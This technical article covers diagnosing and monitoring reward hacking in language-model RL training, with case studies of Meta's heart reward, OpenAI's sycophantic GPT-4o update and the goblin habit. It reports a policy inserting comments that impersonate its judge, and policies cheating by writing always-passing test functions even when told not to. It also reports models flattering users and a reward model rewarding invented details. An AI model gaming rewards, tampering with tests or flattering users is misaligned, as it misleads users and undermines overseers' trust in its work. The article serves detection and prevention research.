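### Telling a pipeline bug from an exploited evaluator

If a reward model never receives the passage, its score for an argument can't depend on which option the passage supports. Suppose A and B are each right half the time. A policy that always picks B and argues for it as persuasively as possible can earn the maximum reward with 50% accuracy. A reward model that does receive the passage but scores confident writing too highly can produce the same two curves. Changing a few lines of code fixes the first problem, but the second requires a better reward.

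| Check | Result that suggests a bug | Result that suggests exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Read the exact text that the policy and the reward model received | Part of the task is missing | Everything is there |
| Score known right and wrong answers written before RL | Right answers score no higher | Right answers score clearly higher |
| Repeat this during training with the policy's latest answers | No better than chance throughout | Good at first, then worse |
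| Swap the passage for an unrelated one | Scores don't change at all | Scores change |
| Train briefly on correctness itself | Accuracy doesn't rise | Accuracy rises |

The first check, which takes the least effort, is to convert the tokens back into text after applying all templates and length limits, because the original dataset will look fine. Chandna and colleagues added an end marker to each programming problem, shortened the problem as the training code would, and counted how often the marker disappeared. This takes a few minutes and covers the whole dataset. Counting how often the policy picks each option is just as quick, and would have revealed the preference for B before RL began.

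The known right and wrong answers should be similar in length and style, or the reward model may separate them by those features instead of correctness. A result near chance can mean either that the reward model's input is missing text or that the model receives all the text but isn't good enough to judge it, so this check is most useful after reading the inputs.

How the scores change over time is the best evidence of exploitation. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge's verdicts set the reward, and the researchers used the known answers only for evaluation. They tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

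MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and FP are the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the wrong and right ones that it rejects. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose a judge reviews 50 right and 50 wrong answers. If it accepts 45 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.70. If it later accepts 48 right and 40 wrong answers, the acceptance rate rises from 55% to 88%, which looks like progress on a reward curve, but MCC falls to 0.25. A judge without the information it needs would have an MCC near 0 from the start and stay there.

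In Kenton and colleagues' run, MCC declined steadily while reward rose, and accuracy peaked at about 73% before falling. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its responses contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge had been informative at the start, so missing inputs can't explain the decline. Adding a critic trained to argue against each solution kept MCC stable for much longer and raised peak accuracy to about 75%, but only when the critic had a word limit. Without one, the critic won nearly every time by writing at length.

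Swapping the prompt tests whether a reward model uses the text it receives. *Poolwise* (2026) describes a thorough version that scores each response under its own prompt, a generic instruction, unrelated prompts, similar prompts, prompts of the same length and rewordings. If changing the passage in the prompt leaves the scores exactly the same, the passage almost certainly isn't reaching the reward model.

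A change in score is less conclusive. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that pairing solutions with the wrong questions made reward models much worse at picking good solutions, but truncating the questions made little difference. A reward model can therefore detect that an answer is off topic without relying on the details of the question, and its scores may look normal even when the question is truncated.

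Wen and colleagues ran the last check in the table, rewarding correctness directly. Accuracy improved, which they took as a sign that their RLHF code worked. If that run used the same shortened passages, the check passed despite a serious bug, because some questions were still answerable. Comparing the trained model's accuracy with a capable model's accuracy on the full input is a better test than looking only for a rise.

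Human evaluation needs a similar test with known answers. Teams can mix wrong answers into each batch and record how many the evaluators accept. The wrong answers have to come from the current policy, because reusing an earlier model's answers would not show whether evaluators now accept more of the policy's errors. In the task-specific experiment, evaluators accepted 41% of the starting model's wrong answers and 65% of the trained policy's.

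## Meta AI and ChatGPT: faults that training metrics caught or missed

Meta and OpenAI have both trained production models on users' reactions as well as paid evaluators' judgments, and both ended up with a model that pleased users in ways the company didn't want. OpenAI has also traced ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to give the model a personality. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, which give summary figures but few training curves.

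### A reward for heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to earn more hearts. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This correlation was slightly stronger than the one for thumbs-up ratings, but it doesn't prove that responses that earn hearts make people keep using the chatbot.

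Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues assembled a million messages, 10% of them with hearts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict the probability of a heart from the response and the preceding conversation. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward model, it isn't trained on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so it is worse at distinguishing whether the user liked the response or was just in a good mood.

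The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The researchers repeatedly sampled four responses to each prompt and trained the policy on the best one, with a KL penalty. They did not use PPO. They combined three rewards, each with its own prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each of the three resulting models then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

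| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a heart | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts and is too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one user may send many.

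The model with a weight of 0.3 clearly did best on hearts. Its reward rose and users approved, much as the evaluators did in Wen and colleagues' experiments, but the separate helpfulness and safety scores showed losses. Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a better sense of their size. By that formula, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the original model's response about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%.

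The policy trained on the helpfulness score, so it isn't a held-out evaluation. That would be a serious problem if the score had risen, but it fell even though training was pushing it up. Adding the reward for hearts at a weight of 0.3 cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%, and Han and colleagues don't give the starting model's score, so the reward for hearts may have damaged helpfulness or only slowed its improvement. Either way, the paper's summary that hearts rose by up to 28% while the model maintained helpfulness and safety overstates how well the 0.3 version did.

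### Why the model kept saying goodbye

Users often leave a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models learned this association, and one answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the 0.3 version said goodbye after each message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

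When a satisfied user thanks a chatbot and it says goodbye, the user may put a heart on the goodbye because of the help that came earlier. Saying goodbye sooner doesn't improve that help.

The goodbyes also account for very little of the increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" does get twice as many hearts as the average message, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total, compared with the 28% increase that Meta measured. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found both with a sentiment classifier and by reading responses. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Counting goodbyes is therefore a convenient way to notice that training is optimizing the policy for hearts, but filtering them out would leave most of the change in place.

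Meta had guarded against one well-known shortcut, response length, by making sure that the reward model's scores hardly depended on it. Average response length changed by no more than 2%. Meta would have had little reason to run the same check on the word "bye".

Before training the policy, Han and colleagues tested how well the reward model predicted hearts for ten earlier models. The correlation between its average score and the change in hearts from real users was 0.95, and they recommend using the score, along with other checks, to decide which models to release. But none of the ten models had trained directly on that score, so the correlation is weak evidence about models that have. For two later models that did train on it, the predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, while the actual increases were 9.7% and 28%. Overoptimization would produce shortfalls like these, but both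 are within the margin of error.

Han and colleagues limited the problem by comparing several weights and favouring 0.1. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, similar to Verma's correctness gate. With this rule, a goodbye would still earn reward at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's fullest account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than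 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late March | Released an earlier update, known internally as GG |
| 24–25 April | Rolled out the new update, known internally as HH |
| 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| 28 April | Began restoring GG, which took about a day |
| 29 April | Published a first explanation |
| 2 May | Published the full account |

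Before HH's release, its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, programming, chat and personality, generally looked good. The A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version, also looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it each day.

The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says it also measures these ratings in A/B tests, so good results in those tests were weak evidence that the reward was sound. The number of users who return each day is no better a check if they return for the flattery.

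Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company chose to trust its numbers over their impressions, and it now calls that the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more precise warning than its own account suggests.

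### What caused the sycophancy

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including the thumbs reward, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Suppose, for example, that a flattering response scores 0.06 less than a plain one under the old rewards, and that each of three changes raises its relative score by 0.03. With any one change, the flattering response still scores 0.03 less, so a test of that change finds nothing wrong. With all three, it scores 0.03 more, and RL starts to reinforce flattery. To find the problem, a test would have to measure flattery in a model trained with all three changes.

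Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs ratings, and that this model was too easy for the policy to exploit. This is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't described the reward in enough detail to confirm it. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-author of the PPO and overoptimization work, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. With hearts and thumbs ratings, the same person always does both. A user who shares a business plan and then rates the reply has a stake in hearing that the plan is good, while a paid labeler usually doesn't.

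The thumbs reward probably doesn't fully explain the sycophancy, because GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and programming. Researchers also disagree about whether sycophancy begins with RLHF. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before any RLHF and a later check that failed to reproduce this on OpenAI's base models.

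Meta's experiment is much more informative about cause because it changed only the weight on one reward. OpenAI hasn't published a similar comparison for GPT-4o or the weight it gave the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy would have remained without that reward.

### The missing test

OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, although its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the release checks didn't include that work. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

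One such test presents the same dispute from each side and checks whether the model agrees with whoever is speaking. The result doesn't depend on whether users like the answer, so a model can't do well by being pleasant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a study that tested 11 models this way on moral conflicts and found that they affirmed both sides in 48% of cases.

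OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and let volunteers try some models before release. OpenAI had said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

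OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. *GPT-5 System Card*, as quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-5s Are Alive*, gives the main GPT-5 model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. By October 2025, OpenAI had also added an evaluation of emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026, when it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model, according to Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

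### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors around the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI contrasts this habit with ordinary model bugs, which show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric and point to a particular change. The goblin habit produced no such signal. OpenAI found it while checking for verbal tics, after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

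The usual curves could hardly have shown this fault. Suppose the share of responses mentioning a goblin grows a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, and each mention earns an extra 0.2 points of reward. Mean reward rises by only 0.002 points. If nothing else about the responses changes, the KL divergence is about 0.04 nats per response, so a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 subtracts about 0.002 points. Both changes are far smaller than the noise between batches.

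OpenAI didn't find the increase alarming at first. It looked again after GPT-5.4, when goblin mentions rose further, and found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt asked for playful language and described the world as complex and strange. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

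OpenAI then examined the rewards, using Codex, its programming agent, to compare outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring the creatures in 16 of them. If the reward were equally likely to favour or disfavour the creatures in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favour them in 16 or more of 21 about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to occur by chance.

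### How a rewarded habit spreads

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of all goblin mentions came from responses without that prompt. To check whether the behavior was spreading, OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions with and without the prompt during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if goblin mentions went from 3% to 9% of Nerdy responses, they might go from 0.03% to 0.09% of other responses. The second increase would look flat on a plot of raw rates, so a team checking for spread should plot each rate relative to its starting value.

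OpenAI thinks that reused data made the habit worse. The reward encouraged playful responses, some of which mentioned creatures. The company then used model-written responses for supervised fine-tuning, so later models learned to use the same words even without a personality prompt. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin".

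The report prompted a small-scale experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used supervised fine-tuning to teach small models to mention goblins, either under a persona prompt or without any system prompt. The persona prompts included the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
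|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit learned only under a persona prompt mostly appeared under that prompt. Once the model had also learned the habit without a prompt, training under the persona made it more common in nearly every context. Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that all prompts share a default persona, so training that changes the default affects every context, while training under a very different persona has little effect elsewhere. In their 4-billion-parameter model, habits tended to stay more narrowly confined when the training prompt was farther from the default, as measured inside the network before training (correlation 0.72).

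This fits OpenAI's theory about reused data. After creature words entered the general fine-tuning data, the default model already had the habit, and further Nerdy training could have spread it easily. But Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on goblin-filled answers, not RL with a reward that slightly favoured them. OpenAI also saw mentions rise outside Nerdy during RL, and doesn't say whether the model had already learned the words from earlier data.

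An ordinary KL penalty applies to the prompts used in training. Zhao and colleagues added one for the default prompt as well, so that a model could change under the training prompt while its default behaviour stayed close to the original. When they taught the smaller model to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the added penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%.

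They also tried it in RL on programming problems with a verifiable reward. The policy could get the full reward by defining its own test function that always passed.

| Training | Accuracy | Cheating under the training prompt | Cheating under a prompt that forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
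| GRPO with KL penalty on the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

With plain GRPO, the policy cheated just as often when the prompt told it not to. Both penalties stopped the cheating, and the penalty on the default prompt kept more of the improvement in accuracy. Accuracy varied by two to six points between repeat runs, though, so that advantage is uncertain.

### Comparing outputs with and without a feature

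| | Meta's hearts | GPT-4o update | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measured | Hearts, helpfulness, safety and length, each separately | Offline evaluations, A/B tests and testers' impressions | Creature words in ChatGPT, and reward with and without them |
| What it didn't measure or publish | Human ratings of helpfulness, and whether users of the new models stayed | Sycophancy, and the effect of the thumbs reward alone | The size of the reward for creature words |
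| First sign of trouble | Lower helpfulness score and unnecessary goodbyes | Expert testers' unease | Complaints about an overfamiliar model |

Meta explained the goodbyes, and OpenAI the goblins, by comparing outputs with and without the suspicious words. Meta checked how often each kind got a heart, and OpenAI checked which kind its rewards scored higher. OpenAI describes no such comparison for GPT-4o, but before training, engineers could have written more flattering versions of ordinary responses and checked whether the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scored them higher.

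Comparing the average scores of responses with and without a feature can mislead, because the two groups usually differ in other ways. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so the Nerdy reward could have scored it higher for its playfulness rather than for the goblin. OpenAI's comparison kept the task the same, which is better than comparing unrelated responses, but it didn't keep the rest of the response the same.

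*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows that having a language model rewrite each response to change only the feature in question can fail, because the model tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typos. The paper's remedy is to rewrite each response twice, first removing the feature and then putting it back, and to compare the two rewrites.

Suppose that mentioning a goblin adds 0.1 to the reward, and that correcting typos adds 0.3.

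| Version | Goblin | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | No | No | 2.2 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | 2.3 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the goblin lowers the reward by 0.2, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, an increase of 0.1. The method works if the rewriting model makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions and those changes affect the reward equally whether or not the feature is present.

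Knowing which features to test is harder. OpenAI checked for goblins because one researcher happened to notice them. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates the search for such features. One language model reads responses with their scores and suggests features that might raise the reward. Other models then rewrite responses to add or remove each feature. The search keeps features that raise the reward but make the response worse according to a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeatedly tries variations on the best candidates.

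Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a public ranking of reward models. On political questions, it preferred responses with three spaces between words. When users asked about events that never happened, adding invented details raised the score by an average of 2.5 points, although the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time. When users wanted support for a conspiracy theory, the reward model favoured responses that praised their vigilance as responsible scepticism. This is close to the fault in GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues found it without training a policy.

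Some preferences appeared only with certain prompts. Putting the answer in a list made no difference on a broad mixture of prompts but added 2.3 points when users asked for a how-to guide. An audit that averages over all prompts could miss such a preference, just as an average over all of ChatGPT's traffic would have hidden how common goblins were in Nerdy responses. Audits should therefore report results separately for each type of prompt and each personality.

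Once a team has found an unwanted preference, it can retrain the reward model on examples that contradict that preference. *RewardExplainer* (2026) did this for three reward models, which then did better on tests of bias while largely keeping their general ability. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one feature redirects optimisation towards others, so the fix may not last. A narrow fix could also easily miss related habits. In the goblin case, OpenAI's search of its fine-tuning data also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

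OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the creature words.

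## Turning the curves into alarms, and how well they work

OpenAI found the goblins because users complained and a researcher remembered a few odd metaphors. An alarm would be more dependable. It needs a measurement and a threshold for acting, and it is of little use without an earlier checkpoint to restore.

### What to log, read and keep

The trainer already computes some of the useful quantities at every step. Others need fresh samples or a judge, so a team can measure them only occasionally. The intervals below suit a run of one or two thousand steps.

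| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Every step | Reward before the KL penalty: mean, median, 99th percentile, and spread among responses to the same prompt |
| | KL from the reference model, with its unit and estimator |
| | Entropy per token, response length and truncation rate |
| | Clip fraction, gradient norm, and share of missing or malformed answers |
| Every 25 to 50 steps | Win rate against the starting model, ordinary and length-controlled, from a judge that plays no part in the reward |
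| | Accuracy on held-out problems with known answers |
| | Number of distinct answers among several samples per prompt |
| | The reward model's scores for a fixed set of good human answers |

Each figure is more useful when split by type of prompt, since an average can hide opposite changes in two types. Hugging Face warns that the prompt can dominate the reward, in which case most of the reward spread in a batch comes from the mix of prompts rather than the policy's behavior. Measuring the spread within each prompt avoids this, although a PPO run that samples one response per prompt will need to sample a few more.

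The evaluation set has to be large enough for the decision it informs. With 500 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points for each checkpoint's win rate and about 3.2 points for the difference between two checkpoints, so a real drop of 3 points will often go unnoticed. Using 2,000 prompts halves both errors, and reusing the same prompts for every checkpoint usually reduces the error of the difference further.

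Someone should also read about 40 responses at each evaluation. A quarter of them can come from a fixed set of prompts, which makes slow changes in style easier to see. Another quarter should be the highest-scoring responses, because reward hacking was worst among these in ByteDance's large RLHF run. The rest can be the responses on which the reward model and the judge disagree most, plus a random sample.

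Reading a sample of responses will usually miss a rare habit. If 1% of responses mention goblins, a random sample of 40 will contain no mention of them about two times out of three. A script that lists the words whose frequency has grown most since the start of training can catch such habits with little effort.

Other faults need different records. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking into four levels by what the policy exploits. At the first level, the policy exploits surface features such as verbosity, which word and length counts can catch. At the second, it takes shortcuts that a check on the final answer can't detect, such as invented reasoning, so someone has to read the working. At the third, it exploits weaknesses in the judge, so the team needs a different judge. At the fourth, it tampers with its tools or tests, so the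 team needs a log of every file it touched and every command it ran.

Saved checkpoints need to go back to before a fault began, which may be long before anyone notices it. In Verma's search-agent run, accuracy started falling somewhere between steps 500 and 1,000, but the run didn't collapse until step 1,302. If the trainer had saved every 50 steps and kept only the latest five checkpoints, the oldest one left at the collapse would have been from step 1,100. It is safer to keep the latest few checkpoints, one from every 200 steps, and the one that has scored best on the held-out evaluation. Each should include the optimiser state, the value network if there is one, and any running averages used to normalise the reward. After a rollback, the team has to change something, as Tai and colleagues did with their research agent, or the run will probably fail again.

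### Patterns that need a second measurement

Each combination below is worth an alarm but could also have an innocent explanation, so whoever responds should do the check in the last column before changing the run.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Faulty explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward up, length up, win rate flat | The evaluation is too small to show a modest gain | The reward model pays for length | Reward at fixed length; length-controlled win rate on more prompts |
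| Reward up, KL up, perplexity of own responses down | The policy has settled on a good format | It has settled on a template that ignores the prompt | Histogram of scores; compare responses to unrelated prompts |
| Entropy down, reward flat | The policy already solves most of its prompts | Its responses have become near-copies | Held-out accuracy; distinct answers per prompt |
| Reward spread within prompts near zero | All the responses are right | All are wrong, or all are alike | Count all-right and all-wrong groups separately; read a whole group |
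| Entropy up, length up, accuracy flat | The policy is trying new approaches | It is rambling | Read the longest responses |
| Length levels off just under the limit | Length has stabilised | More and more responses hit the limit | Truncation rate |
| Reward up, held-out task score down | The evaluation cuts answers off or formats prompts differently | The reward pays for something else, or the policy is losing skills | Fix the format and limit, then judge quality on training-type prompts |
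| KL below zero, reward up | Sampling noise around a very small KL | Sampling settings distort the estimate | Recompute KL over the full vocabulary |
| Reward up, human approval up | The answers are better | The evaluators share the reward's mistakes | Give evaluators known wrong answers from the current policy |
| Gradient norm spikes, clip fraction near 1 | One unusual batch | The sampler and trainer give the same tokens different probabilities | Compare the two sets of probabilities before an update |

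The row on reward spread has some direct evidence from RLHF. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that late in training, as the responses in a group become more alike, reward models often give them all nearly identical scores. The scores are rarely exactly equal, so counting groups with zero spread will miss the problem, and GRPO will magnify the negligible differences that remain.

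A mismatch between the chat templates used in training and evaluation is easy to overlook. A chat template is the fixed text that surrounds each message before the model receives it. If the templates differ, the policy is tested on prompts that look different from those it trained on. According to Verma, the sign of this fault is a high rate of malformed answers in evaluation and none in training. Verma recommends storing a fingerprint of the template with each run to make a mismatch obvious.

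### Why a KL limit does not transfer

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* advised TRL users to keep KL between 0 and 10 so that the policy's text stays close to the reference model's. The lower limit is sound because true KL can't be negative, but the FAQ gives no experiment or derivation for the upper limit.

Response length alone changes what a KL of 10 means. The sampling settings in the same guide allow 32 new tokens. If KL is a sum over the response, as in TRL's PPO trainer, 10 nats is 0.31 nats per token over 32 tokens but only 0.01 over a 1,000-token answer, which could be a barely noticeable change in wording.

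Whether an alarm fires on a single response or a small batch also depends on which KL estimator the trainer uses. Take the three-token example from the first section and a 50-token response that uses the likeliest token at every position. About a fifth of 50-token responses would do this. K1 gives a KL of 33 nats for this response and K3 gives 9, while the true value, averaged over all responses, is 28. Only the K1 estimate exceeds the limit. Over a large batch, the averages of the two estimators agree.

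Even with length and estimator fixed, the right limit depends on the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula can be used to estimate how much a poorly chosen limit loses. In the worked example, where quality peaks at 20 nats, stopping at 10 loses about 5% of the possible gain. With the better reward model, where quality peaks at 106 nats, it loses a third. A limit of 10 is cautious for runs like these, since it stops them before quality starts to fall.

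It would have caught the two failed 1-billion-parameter summarisation runs, but not the early loss of accuracy in Sahoo and Shenk's legal run.

A pilot run is a better way to set a KL limit. The team trains with a weak KL penalty or none, has an independent judge rate eight or ten checkpoints, and notes the KL at which win rate stops rising. The team has to measure this value again whenever the reward model, typical response length or KL estimator changes.

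### One practitioner's catalogue

In a catalogue of failures, Verma tracks entropy, reward and its spread, KL, gradient norm and the rate of malformed output, and reports that these usually give warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. This is one practitioner's experience from runs on one or a few GPUs, with verifiable rewards rather than a learned reward model.

| Failure | Signature | Typical steps | First remedies |
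|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, responses become identical, KL spikes | 20–50 | Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov, lower learning rate |
| Advantage collapse | Reward spread vanishes because every group is all right or all wrong | 30–80 | Filter prompts, sample more responses per prompt |
| Late collapse | A stable run fails suddenly after entropy has drifted down at a constant learning rate | 80–200 | Reduce the learning rate over time |
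| Repetition | Reward is flat or up, KL rises, a separate judge's score falls | 50–150 | KL coefficient of at least 0.005, repetition penalty |
| Length bias | Median length climbs while accuracy levels off | 100–200 | Change how the loss averages tokens, cap length |

The catalogue is most useful for separating failures that look alike. For example, reward spread vanishes in both of the first two failures, but an entropy bonus won't help if the prompts are too easy or too hard.

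The thresholds transfer less well between runs. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or KL exceeds about 0.5, and calls these starting points. The dashboard chapter doesn't specify whether 0.5 is per token or per response. For a 500-token answer, the limit would be 250 nats if it is per token and 0.5 nats if it is per response. The entropy floor would have caught the first search-agent run, which ended at 0.070. But Cui and colleagues' policies made most of their progress while entropy was falling, so a fixed floor can also interrupt a run that is still learning. The step ranges also depend on batch size and learning rate.

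For length bias, Verma recommends averaging the loss within each response and then across responses. This conflicts with evidence from Liu and colleagues, who blame the same averaging in standard GRPO for long wrong answers. Verma also suggests Dr. GRPO as an alternative, which avoids the conflict.

The promised warning of 30 to 100 steps also depends on reward eventually falling, but in the most important RLHF failures it keeps rising. Verma's entries for repetition and length bias cover this case because they compare reward with a separate measure of quality. That comparison is the part of the catalogue that applies best to RLHF.

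Waiting for ten consecutive bad readings reduces false alarms. Suppose a team watches 10 curves for 2,000 steps and sets an alarm at 3 standard deviations in the bad direction. With normally distributed noise, a healthy run would set off about 27 alarms. Requiring ten bad readings in a row would remove nearly all of them if successive readings were independent, but real curves drift, so some would remain.

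### Detectors and their error rates

Automated detectors raise an alarm based on such measurements. Recall is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

The simplest detector tracks the correlation between the proxy reward and a measure of true quality. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) use a version that raises an alarm when this correlation, over a window of 50 time steps, falls more than 0.5 below its level early in training. It was one of six detectors they tested on games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the six together had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. They chose the thresholds by cross-validation on those same episodes, so performance on a new environment could be worse.

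Sahoo and Shenk applied the idea to a language model, computing the correlation after their legal run had finished. It stayed near zero while the smoothed proxy reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7. The correlation was low from the start because the reward did not depend on correctness. An alarm triggered by a correlation below a set minimum would therefore have fired at once, but one triggered by a drop would not have fired.

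The minimum can't be close to 1, which Sahoo and Shenk give as the healthy value. If scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that a reward model ranks a random pair correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is their correlation. A reward model that is right on 70% of pairs therefore has a correlation of only 0.59 with quality. With 50 responses, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.14, so small dips mean nothing. It also helps to compare responses to the same prompt, because easy prompts can raise both scores and make a poor reward model look well correlated.

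Sahoo and Shenk's second detector, the Regret Gap, is

(gain in proxy reward) − α × (gain in true reward)

The exchange rate between the two rewards, α, is fit on the first tenth of the run, assuming that both rewards move together during that period. That assumption failed within the calibration period, because held-out accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% by step 45 of 476. The gap still ended at about 1.1, but a team shouldn't calibrate an alarm on training steps it hasn't checked.

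Both detectors need a true reward, which isn't available at every step of RLHF. An evaluator stress test instead changes a response in a way that shouldn't affect its quality, such as removing headings, and measures how the score changes. If RL raised a response's reward by 1.0, and the gain shrinks to 0.2 without the headings, most of the gain came from formatting.

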